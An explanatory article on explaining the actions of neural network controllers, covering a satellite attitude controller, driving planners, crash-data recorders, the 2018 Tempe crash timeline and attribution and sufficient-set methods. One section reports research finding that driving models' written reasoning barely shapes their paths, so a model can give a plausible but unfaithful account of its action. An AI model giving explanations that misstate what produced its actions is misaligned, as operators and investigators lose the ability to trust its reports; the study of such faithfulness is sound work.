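# Explaining the Actions of Neural Network Controllers in Safety-Critical Systems

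## Neural network controllers and what it means to explain an action

A controller is the part of a system that turns measurements into actions on the physical world. Examples include a thermostat and the circuit that stops a lift level with the floor. Engineers traditionally wrote a controller's rule as a formula or a list of conditions, so anyone could read the rule to find out why the controller had acted. A neural network controller uses a trained network instead. The network is a chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions with thousands or billions of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure. An engineer can read every weight without finding a recognizable reason for the controller's action.

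Take a car closing on a stopped lorry. Ten times a second the controller receives the car's speed and the distance to the lorry, and it outputs a rate of braking. The rule that maps each situation to an action is called the policy, usually written π:

aₜ = π(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the more general form, in which π maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, so that the same situation can lead to different actions on different occasions. A second equation covers the world's side:

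sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

where f is the physics of the car and wₜ stands for whatever the controller has no influence over, such as the lorry moving off. Each action changes the situation that the controller meets next, and engineers call this arrangement the closed loop.

A made-up example shows why the loop matters. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and the lorry is 40 metres ahead, so stopping in time takes steady braking of 5 m/s². If the network outputs only 3 m/s² for the first second, the car is then travelling at 17 m/s with 21.5 metres left, and stopping in time takes 6.7 m/s². A passenger asks why the car braked so hard. "Because the lorry was 21.5 metres ahead" is correct for that instant, but it leaves out the weak braking in the previous second, which made the hard braking necessary.

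### Three designs

The car in this example has the simplest design, a small network with a few measurements as input. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example, a network that turns InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite from the universities of Würzburg and Berlin, towards a commanded orientation. Once a second the network receives 39 numbers: the error in orientation, the rotation rates, the wheel speeds, the magnetic field and a few related quantities, most of them for both the current second and the one before, plus the network's own last action. Three layers of 64 neurons turn these into three torque commands for the reaction wheels, spinning masses that rotate the satellite the opposite way when they speed up. In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the satellite took 114 seconds to come within one degree of its target on all three axes, which Djebko and colleagues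 describe as the first success in orbit for an AI-based attitude controller. The layer sizes imply about 11,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards but still far too many to read. But every input is a named physical quantity, so we can at least ask about the network's actions in terms of those quantities.

The second design is a planner that sits between perception and actuation. A perception system turns camera and other sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it, the planner picks a path, and a lower-level controller turns the path into steering and braking. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) work with a planner of this kind, a network that scores candidate paths so that the car can follow the best one. Between the input and the scores, the network computes an internal representation, which is a long list of unnamed numbers. This design has one advantage for explanation: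 the planner also scores the paths it rejects, so the question "why this path rather than that one?" has a definite meaning.

A car may still drive a different path from the one its planner scored highest. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper, built at the self-driving company Motional, that takes a rough path from any planner and optimises it to be safe, comfortable and physically drivable. The team ran it on cars in Las Vegas with one learned planner and one classical planner. If a car using the wrapper swings wider than its planner proposed, the planner's scores cannot explain the difference.

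In the third design, which the driving literature calls end-to-end, a single network turns camera images into movements. Atakishiyev and colleagues contrast it with the older modular pipeline. When a modular car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the perception system listed the pedestrian, and so find which module failed. A pure end-to-end network has no such list. Developers accept this loss because errors in a modular car accumulate from one module to the next, whereas a single network can be trained as a whole for the final task of driving. A recent variety is the vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. NVIDIA says it deploys one, Alpamayo, in its DRIVE AV software alongside a second, safety-certified system for perception and planning. The company says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA version, the end-to-end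 network does the core driving and the parallel classical system adds guardrails.

The second system in the Mercedes is an example of a safety layer: a separate mechanism, usually with written rules, that can overrule the learned controller. Any of the three designs can have one. The satellite has a "Safety Cage" that caps the torque and wheel speed and switches the network off if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. Process plants are starting to look similar. A trade-press report of October 2025, Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, describes learned agents that directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator and then connected them to its existing plant control system in order to keep that system's safety functions. (The algorithm's name suggests a kernel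 method rather than a neural network, so this is a close relative of the controllers discussed here. An operator in the control room would have much the same questions about it.)

### How an action differs from a loan decision

People who discuss explanations of automated decisions often have in mind a case like a refused loan. The lender makes one decision about one applicant from one file, the decision does not change the file, and the lender can take a week to explain the decision.

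A controller acts far more often than that. One experiment on the satellite could last up to 15 minutes, or 900 actions, and the satellite is slow compared with a car. Someone who asks "why did it do that?" usually means a stretch of behaviour, such as a swerve, and somebody has to decide where the stretch begins.

The actions also depend on one another, and on hardware that may not respond as commanded. During a manoeuvre on 8 December 2025, the satellite's network commanded a positive torque from one wheel. The wheel did nothing for several seconds, then suddenly sped up, and the same thing happened again straight afterwards. An explanation of the network's later corrections that leaves out the stuck wheel would be badly incomplete, even if it described each computation correctly.

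Closely imitating an expert's actions doesn't guarantee a safe run, either. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained networks to imitate an expert optimisation program that controls a simulated pressurised-water reactor by adding or diluting boron as power demand changes. They then tested each network alone in 1,000 simulated 48-hour runs. The network closest to the expert, with an average gap of about 0.7% in its actions, stayed inside the safety limit in 95.3% of runs. Another, with a gap of about 0.8%, did so in 97.8%. The gaps overlap too much to rank the two networks reliably by accuracy, but step-by-step accuracy was clearly a poor guide to safety. When the same two networks only supplied a starting guess and the expert program computed the final action, every run stayed inside the limit. An engineer could therefore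 say of each action that the network did almost exactly what the expert would have done, be right on average to within 1%, and still be unable to explain why a particular run exceeded the limit.

A controller's actions are also quantities. The question "Why was I refused?" implies a comparison with approval, but braking at 6.7 m/s² has no single alternative. Someone might want to know why the car braked at all, or why it braked at 6.7 m/s² rather than 5, and the inputs that explain why it braked may have little to do with how hard it braked. Whoever gives the explanation has to choose the comparison and state it.

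Finally, something other than the network may have determined the action. In the satellite's first test, the Safety Cage capped the change in wheel speed at 50 rpm per second, while the network had trained with a limit of about 336. Whenever the network commanded a larger change than the cap allowed, the satellite's motion reflected the cap, which an operator had chosen. Kenny and colleagues report a comparable case on the road, in which built-in rules overrode the planner near a cyclist.

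### Who asks, and what each of them needs

To explain an action is to account for why π gave this output in this situation, while to explain a policy is to describe what π does across a range of situations, for instance that it brakes earlier in rain. A description of the policy can be true in general but wrong about a particular action. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls these two kinds of explanation "local" and "global", and also considers whether the explanation has to arrive before, during or after the event. Its list of people who ask for explanations also includes manufacturers, courts and insurers. For controllers, most of the people who ask fall into five groups.

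| Who asks | Typical question | When | About |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator (safety driver, remote pilot, plant operator) | Do I need to take over? | During | One action |
| Engineer | What do I change so that this stops happening? | In development and after a fault | Both |
| Accident investigator | What happened, and could it happen again in similar systems? | After | One action, then the policy |
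| Certifier | Is there any permitted situation in which it does something dangerous? | Before | The policy |
| Injured person | Why did this happen to me, and who answers for it? | After | One action |

The operator has the least time. Atakishiyev and colleagues put the whole handover from car to human driver, from the request to the driver's first manoeuvre, at a few seconds in most cases. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read is useless here, however accurate, and a single correct word on a screen might be more useful.

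A certifier has months to assess a controller, but has to cover situations that have never occurred. Spacecraft engineers usually test a network by simulating it from many randomly chosen starting points. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (European Space Agency, 2024) points out that this leaves every point in between untested, and that neural networks are known to fail on particular inputs that look harmless. The agency's project instead computes polynomials that describe the trajectories from a whole region of starting points, and a bound on the error. This can give a certifier a guarantee about, for example, the closest approach between two spacecraft. It doesn't explain why the network fired a thruster at a given moment, but the certifier may not need that explanation.

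McDermid and colleagues argue that technical explanation methods describe how an output came about but do not give good reasons for it, so they can't justify an outcome to the person it hurt. Suppose a car hits a cyclist, and a method shows that the network gave little weight to a faint shape at the roadside. Whether that was acceptable depends on decisions people made in development, such as which data they trained on and how many false alarms they would tolerate in order to miss fewer pedestrians. An answer to the cyclist therefore has to cover those decisions, whether or not any law entitles the cyclist to hear it. McDermid and colleagues would count the cyclist among their "prediction-recipients", people whom a system affects without their using it. Their examples of that group are mortgage applicants, offenders in custody and hospital patients, who usually have a human expert between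 them and the machine, while the cyclist has none.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A false explanation could satisfy any of these five people. A faithful explanation states what produced the action inside the system, while a plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful even when nobody intends to mislead. In a road test that Kenny and colleagues describe, the driver attributed the car's behaviour to a traffic cone, but the planner's internal representation had matched the concept "approaching stopped vehicle".

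Driving models that write out their reasoning before they output a path are a more worrying example, because the explanation seems to come from the controller itself. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the path depends on this reasoning. They built about 50,000 training examples from recordings of real driving. Each contained camera images, a text description of the car's speed, recent positions and destination, a written piece of reasoning, and the path the human driver took. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after being shown the driver's path, so the training texts were after-the-fact rationales. They were very plausible, and human reviewers who checked about 5,000 of them sent back only two.

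Song and colleagues then trained versions of the model with different parts missing. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the driving scores, but removing the data on the car's own state and route lowered them a lot. A version given only the text about the car's state, history and route, with no images or reasoning, scored as well as the full model or better. Further training that rewarded good paths and reasoning before planning didn't substantially restore the link between the reasoning and the planned path. On this evidence, a model could write that it is slowing for a red light while its planned path comes mostly from the car's current speed and recent positions.

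The comparison is a little weaker than it first looks because it uses separately trained networks, and a network that can drive well without written reasoning might still use the reasoning when it has some. Song and colleagues also found that, while producing the path, the model attended more to data on the car's state than to either the images or the reasoning. That fits their interpretation, though attention is only a rough guide to what causes an output. A more direct test would be to change "red light" to "green light" in one trained model's reasoning, keep everything else the same, and see whether the path changes.

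## Recording an event and finding which component acted

An engineer can change one phrase and keep everything else the same only if they can rerun the controller on the moment in question. Most other methods of explanation also require this. So the first step is to establish what the controller received, what it output and what the vehicle then did. If the record is wrong, the engineer could explain an action that never happened.

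### What a re-run needs

The formula aₜ = π(sₜ) hides several things that somebody has to store. Written out more fully, one step of a controller is:

(aₜ, hₜ) = π(oₜ, hₜ₋₁, θ, ξₜ)

Here oₜ is the sensor data, hₜ₋₁ is whatever the software carried over from earlier moments, θ is the set of weights, and ξₜ stands for any random numbers. A complete record contains:

- The sensor input in the form that the network received. Video compressed for storage is a different input from the original frames.
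- The network version and weights, together with the code that prepares the input. The developer may have updated both since the event.
- The internal state carried over, such as the past positions of a tracked object or, on the satellite, the network's own last action.
- The random seeds, which are the starting values of the random-number generators, if the controller uses any.
- The software timing: which camera frame and which lidar sweep (a scan of distances by laser) the software combined, and how old each was.
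- The command sent to the brakes, steering or motors.
- The command executed, for example the measured brake pressure or wheel speed.

The network's internal representation isn't on the list. An engineer who has the first five items can compute it again by re-running the network.

### Why a replay can differ from the event

"Replay" can mean three things. A playback shows the recorded signals and computes nothing new. A re-run feeds the recorded inputs to the software again. A simulation also runs the software, but lets its outputs affect the inputs it receives next.

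A re-run can give a different action even with the right weights and inputs. Computers round the numbers they store, so the order of additions can affect the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and another chip, or even another run on the same chip, may combine the parts in a different order. The effect is usually far too small to matter, except near a cut-off. If the scores for "bicycle" and "other" are almost equal, a tiny change can swap the label that the planner uses.

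Timing can also make a re-run differ from the original event. A planner usually takes the latest available list of objects. If a list arrived five milliseconds late during the event, the planner used the older one, but a re-run on an idle office computer may supply the newer one.

An engineer can test a re-run by starting it well before the event, so that the carried-over state has time to build up, and comparing each command with the logged one. Comparing intermediate signals also helps, because two errors can cancel out in the final command. If the software involves chance, the engineer should repeat the run many times and report how often the action appears. The engineer can also run a deliberately wrong version of the network as a control, because a match is weak evidence if the wrong version matches too. On an empty straight road, for example, almost any version would hold the same speed.

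The comparison is reliable only until the re-run's actions first differ meaningfully from the recorded ones. If the car braked at 3 m/s² but the re-run commands 5 m/s², the next recorded distance still comes from a car that braked at 3 m/s². From then on, the software receives inputs that its new actions would not have produced.

### Comparing the signals at each interface

An interface is a point where one component passes a signal to another. If the recorder stores the signal on both sides of each interface, an investigator can often find which component acted without examining the network's internals.

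| Compare | With | A difference points to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What was on the road | The perception system's list of objects | A sensor or the perception system |
| The planner's chosen path or command | The command after any checks | The safety layer or a wrapper |
| The software's command | The driver's pedal and steering inputs | A human takeover |
| The command sent | The measured response | The actuator, or a delay |

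The planner takes a list of objects and outputs a path, so an investigator must also check whether the path was reasonable for that list. With an end-to-end network, the comparison can only start at the network's output.

In the satellite's first test, this method would attribute some of the motion to the 50 rpm cap. In the cyclist test that Kenny and colleagues describe, it attributes the stop to a backup system. The method works less well when a component fails to act. If a safety layer should have braked but didn't, the signal is the same before and after it, so the investigator also needs to know what the layer's rules required.

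### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running software developed by Uber's self-driving division, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning fault, reconstructed the event from the car's data. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

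| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
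| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; suppression ends, an alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
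| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

Investigators had about 39 minutes of Uber's recordings and a playback that Uber prepared at their request. They checked the motion data against the 8 to 15 seconds held in Volvo's own modules, and the two agreed. They couldn't check the labels this way because only Uber's system had recorded them.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failure. The trouble began with classification, because the software never labelled her a "pedestrian". Each time it changed her label, it stopped using the earlier positions that showed her walking across the road to predict her path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

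The right label might not have been enough. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their measured speed to predict a crossing if the label stayed the same. The failure therefore can't be attributed to perception alone.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back emergency braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. After the second, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an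 alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB figures suggests that the software's braking limits mattered a great deal, as well as the one-second suppression. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance takes braking of about 8.4 m/s². Local police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. Without the suppression but with the same limits, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at around 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and braking of 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The suppression explains why the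 car didn't brake hard in the last second, but hard braking was only needed because of the earlier path predictions.

The car slowed by about 4 mph before the alert sounded because the software had planned to slow down 3.6 seconds before impact, for a right turn at the next junction. Anyone with only the speed column would probably conclude that the car was reacting to the woman. A communication delay hid whether the later emergency slowdown started before the operator turned the wheel, so it is unknown whether the brakes ever carried it out.

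The operator had looked down towards the centre console for about five of the last six seconds, and she braked only after the impact. The board named her failure to monitor the road, while distracted by her phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Comparing signals can show that she gave no input until the last moment, but not how much a company should rely on a person to watch a car that usually drives itself.

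Another component, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the collision. Each company was testing its own product, and both simulations show what a different system would have done without reproducing the original action.

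The timeline also does not show why the label kept changing. To find out, investigators would have to re-run the classifier on the recorded sensor data and determine which parts of the data affected the label.

### What recorders must hold

Uber's test car recorded far more than an ordinary car has to. The US rule on event data recorders, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, doesn't require manufacturers to fit one, but any they do fit must record data such as speed, throttle position, brake use, seat-belt use, airbag timing and the change in velocity during the crash. The original rule covers the five seconds before the crash at two readings a second. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, generally starting in September 2027. The rule doesn't require a record of what driving software detected or planned. SAE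 International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) sets out a minimum set of data for this, because a car without a human driver may hold the only evidence of how it crashed. It is a recommended practice from an engineering standards body, so following it is voluntary.

UN regulations cover two kinds of recorder. Regulation No. 160 covers ordinary crash recorders, which do not store the location, the driver's details, or the date and time, but must record whether a sensor has failed. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a second device called a data storage system for automated driving. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that this device's records help to show whether the human or the system was in control.

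The latest UN regulation, No. 185, extends the second device to driverless vehicles. The UN's vehicle-rules forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

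GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the guidance behind the draft's recording rules in its *DSSAD guidance document*. According to this summary, the device must store time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safer state. It must also store a series of readings around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. A proposed amendment to the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would make images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. The expert group was still discussing near misses in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A car that swerves dangerously but hits nothing may therefore leave no detailed record from which to explain its actions.

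Neither the US list nor these accounts of the UN rules include a duty to store the network's internal state, weights or random seeds. The closest requirement is in Regulation No. 157, which requires manufacturers to make the software version at each recorded event identifiable. Storage space does little to justify the omission, since a representation of 4,000 two-byte numbers, saved ten times a second for 30 seconds, takes up 2.4 megabytes. But an engineer can recompute the representation from a complete record, so missing original sensor data and missing state carried over from before the recording starts are more serious gaps.

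At Tempe, an ordinary crash recorder would have shown the car losing a little speed before impact. The new kind of data storage system could also have shown that the software was in control almost until impact, and perhaps which objects it had detected. Even then, the one-second suppression would have been hard to find, because its only effect on the car's motion was the absence of hard braking. Investigators needed Uber's logs and its account of the design. The law determines whether investigators or an injured person can obtain such material after a crash.

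## Finding which inputs determined an action

The question of which inputs determined an action has at least three kinds of answer. An attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the action, relative to a chosen baseline. A sufficient set is a set of inputs that, held at their actual values, guarantees the action whatever the other inputs are. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the action. All three can be correct about the same action and still identify different inputs.

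An invented controller with a single unit is small enough to work out all three by hand. Its inputs are the closing speed v, the gap to the vehicle ahead g and the lateral offset y, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

s = 1.5v − 2g + 0.2y + 0.3

and brakes if s is above 0. At the moment in question v = 0.8, g = 0.3 and y = 0.5, so s = 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the car brakes.

### Attribution

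The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is how fast s changes as one input changes. Here the gradients are 1.5 for speed, −2 for the gap and 0.2 for the offset. They are the same in every situation, so they describe the policy and not this particular braking. To explain the braking, we also need to know how far each input was from some comparison situation, called the baseline. For this controller,

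attribution of input i = weight of i × (actual value − baseline value)

and the attributions add up to the difference in s between the actual situation and the baseline.

| Baseline (v, g, y) | s at the baseline | Speed | Gap | Offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow traffic (0.2, 0.4, 0.5) | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Open road (0.7, 0.9, 0.5) | −0.35 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.60 | 0.10 |

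The car braked mainly because of its speed when compared with slow traffic, and mainly because of the gap when compared with an open road. Both rows are correct, but they answer different questions. The slow-traffic row is the relevant one for a passenger who asks why the car braked here when it didn't in the queue a minute ago. The all-zeros row comes from leaving the baseline at a default, and it makes little sense here. A gap of zero means that the vehicles are touching, so the actual gap counts against braking, and the controller would brake at the baseline too. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it states its baseline. Lenders face the same choice of baseline when they list the main reasons for refusing credit.

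In a larger network the gradient varies from one situation to another, so multiplying by a fixed weight no longer works. There are three common replacements. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual values x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Shapley values come from game theory. Start with every input at its baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output moves at each switch. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders:

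φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [s(S ∪ {i}) − s(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, n is the number of inputs, and s(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest are at baseline. Calculating the values exactly takes 8 runs of the network for three inputs, but would take about 550 billion for the 39 inputs of the InnoCube satellite's controller, so software such as SHAP estimates them instead.

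A local linear fit, as in the method LIME, generates many situations close to the actual one, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. It chooses the coefficients b to minimise

Σₖ wₖ (s(xₖ) − b₀ − Σᵢ bᵢxₖᵢ)²

where the weight wₖ is larger for situations closer to the actual one. The coefficients then serve as local gradients. On the braking controller all of these methods agree, because the controller is already a linear formula.

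### Sufficient sets

Suppose we hold the speed and the gap at their actual values and let the offset be anything from 0 to 1. Then s = 0.9 + 0.2y, which is never below 0.9, so the car always brakes and the set {v, g} is sufficient. If we hold the speed and offset but let the gap rise to 1, s falls to −0.4 and the car doesn't brake. If we hold the gap and offset but let the speed fall to 0, s falls to −0.2 and again the car doesn't brake. Every sufficient set must therefore include both the speed and the gap, so {v, g} is the only minimal one, meaning that no input can be dropped from it.

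For a network, a program called a verifier or solver does this checking. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. The procedure starts with all the inputs fixed, then frees each one in turn and uses the solver to check whether any values of the free inputs would change the action. It fixes the input again if some would, and leaves it free if the solver proves that none would. After one pass, the inputs that remain fixed form a minimal set, though checking them in another order could produce a smaller one.

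A sufficient set needs a range for the free inputs instead of a baseline, and the choice of range matters just as much. If the closing speed can only lie between 0.6 and 1, the gap alone is sufficient, because s never falls below 0.6. If no input can move by more than 0.05 from its actual value, s can't fall by more than 0.185, so the car brakes even with no inputs held fixed. The minimal sufficient set is then empty and doesn't explain why the car braked. A very wide range includes situations that could never happen, and the set may need more inputs to rule them out.

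### The smallest change

Braking stops when s falls to 0. This happens if the gap g alone rises from 0.3 to 0.8, or if the speed v alone falls from 0.8 to 0.133. No change in the offset alone is enough. The smallest single-input change is therefore in the gap, although speed scored well above it in the slow-traffic attribution.

If several inputs can change at once and we measure the size of a change as a straight-line distance, the nearest situation without braking has v = 0.56, g = 0.62 and y = 0.47. It is 0.40 away, compared with 0.5 when only the gap changes. The combined change is harder to describe, and it includes a shift in the offset too small to be worth mentioning. The result also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Half the scale for the gap might be 50 metres and two-thirds of the scale for speed might be 13 m/s, and nothing in the network determines which of these is the smaller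 change.

For a network with hidden layers, an engineer can change the input along the gradient until the action changes, but this may not find the smallest change that works. A solver can prove that no input change within a certain distance alters the action. The engineer also has to check that the changed input describes a possible situation. For example, changing only one of the satellite's two successive readings of a quantity may describe a motion that no satellite could make.

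Smallest changes can be used to find sufficient sets. Bassan and colleagues call a set of inputs a "contrastive example" if altering those inputs can change the action. Every sufficient set contains at least one input from every contrastive example. In the braking case, {v} and {g} are both contrastive examples, so any sufficient set must include both v and g. One can compute the smallest sufficient set by finding all the minimal contrastive examples, then finding the smallest set that includes at least one input from each. This is often faster than a direct search because neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes, so small contrastive examples are easy to find.

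### What hidden layers change

Suppose the controller now outputs a braking strength b, and a hidden layer of two units limits it to 0.6:

b = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 0.6)

At s = 1.0 the braking is at its limit, and a small change to any input leaves it there. Every gradient is therefore zero, even though the speed and the gap produced the braking. A local linear fit to situations within 0.1 of the actual inputs also gives zero for every input. Against the slow-traffic baseline, integrated gradients gives 0.49 to speed and 0.11 to the gap, while Shapley values give 0.55 and 0.05. Both pairs add up to 0.6. They differ because the Shapley calculation includes an order in which speed changes first and takes the braking to its limit, leaving nothing for the gap to add. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all assume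 that the network behaves almost linearly near the situation in question.

Hidden layers can also give an action more than one sufficient set. Suppose one hidden unit triggers braking whenever v is above 0.7, and another triggers it whenever g is below 0.35. At v = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the speed alone is sufficient and so is the gap alone. Changing only one of them makes no difference, so an engineer who tests the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that it is unsound to free several inputs together just because each passed a separate check, since two inputs that are irrelevant one at a time can be critical together.

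The solver's task also becomes much harder. For the one-unit controller, it only has to set each free input to the end of its range that gives the lower s. In a ReLU network, a common type, each hidden unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum, and the formula for the whole network depends on which units output zero. With 64 hidden units, there are up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

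When the output is a quantity such as a torque, almost any change to the inputs alters it slightly. The 2025 paper by Bassan and colleagues therefore adds a tolerance. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing those inputs keeps the output within, say, 0.5 m/s² of the braking that occurred.

### Explaining several steps at once

Most of this work concerns a single decision, but physics links a controller's decisions from step to step. Suppose braking lowers the closing speed by 0.1 at each step, and the gap shrinks by a tenth of the closing speed. One step after the example, v = 0.7 and g = 0.22, and s is at least 0.91 whatever the offset, so the car brakes again. Explaining each step separately would give four inputs, the speed and the gap at both steps. But the speed and gap at the first step determine those at the second, so these two inputs are enough to explain both actions.

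Bassan and colleagues turned this into a general method in their 2023 paper. They describe a run as k states, k actions, and a rule for which state can follow which. A sufficient set may include inputs from any of the k steps, and holding those inputs fixed must guarantee all k actions in every run the rule allows. Checking this directly means giving the solver k linked copies of the network, which quickly becomes too slow. They instead take the steps in order. The solver frees as many inputs as it can at step 1 while all later inputs stay fixed, then moves on to step 2, keeping the set chosen for step 1. Each check then needs only one copy of the network.

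The program finds the smallest set of inputs by working backwards from contrastive examples. In the braking case, the controller would not brake at the second step if the gap there were 0.725. But the gap can't be 0.725 if the first-step values stay as they were, so this change only counts together with a change at the first step. The program traces every such change back through the run, discards the impossible ones, and finds the smallest set that includes at least one input from each remaining change.

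They tested this on two simulated navigation tasks. In GridWorld, a network with two layers of 8 neurons moves an agent around a 10 by 10 grid, using 8 inputs for its own position, the target's position and nearby obstacles. In TurtleBot, a network with two layers of 32 neurons steers a model of a real wheeled robot, using seven lidar distances and the angle and distance to the target as its 9 inputs. The longest runs had 14 steps in GridWorld and 8 in TurtleBot. They also explained the opening part of every run, which made 931 GridWorld cases and 647 TurtleBot cases, and allowed three hours per step. The averages below cover only the cases that finished.

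| Method | GridWorld: inputs in set, time, finished | TurtleBot: inputs in set, time, finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step separately | 34, 1 s, 99.9% | 24, 1 s, 100% |
| Minimal set, all steps at once | 33, 304 s, 98% | 6, 1,084 s, 91.2% |
| Minimal set, steps in order | 18, 1 s, 99.7% | 6, 764 s, 97.1% |
| Smallest set, all steps at once | 14, 405 s, 29.8% | 6, 2,228 s, 27.1% |
| Smallest set, steps in order | 7, 1,396 s, 17.9% | 6, 637 s, 28.8% |
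| Smallest set, working backwards | 7, 39 s, 99.7% | 5, 267 s, 96.8% |

Including the physics makes explanations much smaller. In one eight-step GridWorld run with 64 input values, five were enough to guarantee the whole path. These were part of the agent's starting location and a single sensor reading at the sixth step. An engineer could read and check an explanation of that size.

However, the guarantee depends on how accurately the rule describes which state can follow which. For TurtleBot, the team used runs in which every step except possibly the last was a turn on the spot. A 30-degree turn moves each lidar reading to the neighbouring position and leaves the distance to the target unchanged. This rule is easy to write down exactly, but no rule this simple describes a car following a lorry.

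Bassan and colleagues also checked whether LIME and SHAP find sufficient sets. Each method selected as many inputs as there were in the smallest sufficient set found by Bassan and colleagues' own method. For single steps, LIME's selection was sufficient in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, while SHAP's was sufficient in 2% of GridWorld cases and 23% of TurtleBot cases. For two or more steps, neither method exceeded about 2%. This is a harsh test, because one wrong input out of five counts as a failure and neither method is designed to find sufficient sets. But it shows that the top five inputs on an attribution list can't be presented as the five that guaranteed the action.

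Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux reached a similar result in automated planning. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* traces a whole sequence of decisions back to facts about the starting state. In its running example, a traveller has to use a toll road and has neither cash nor a pass. The policy sends her to a cash machine, then to the toll gate, then on to her destination. The minimal explanation leaves out the fact that it is Friday but includes the fact that it is sunny, because in the rain this policy would have driven her to the cash machine and then bought a pass online. An unexpected fact like this is useful to an engineer because, in a minimal explanation, it must affect what the policy does.

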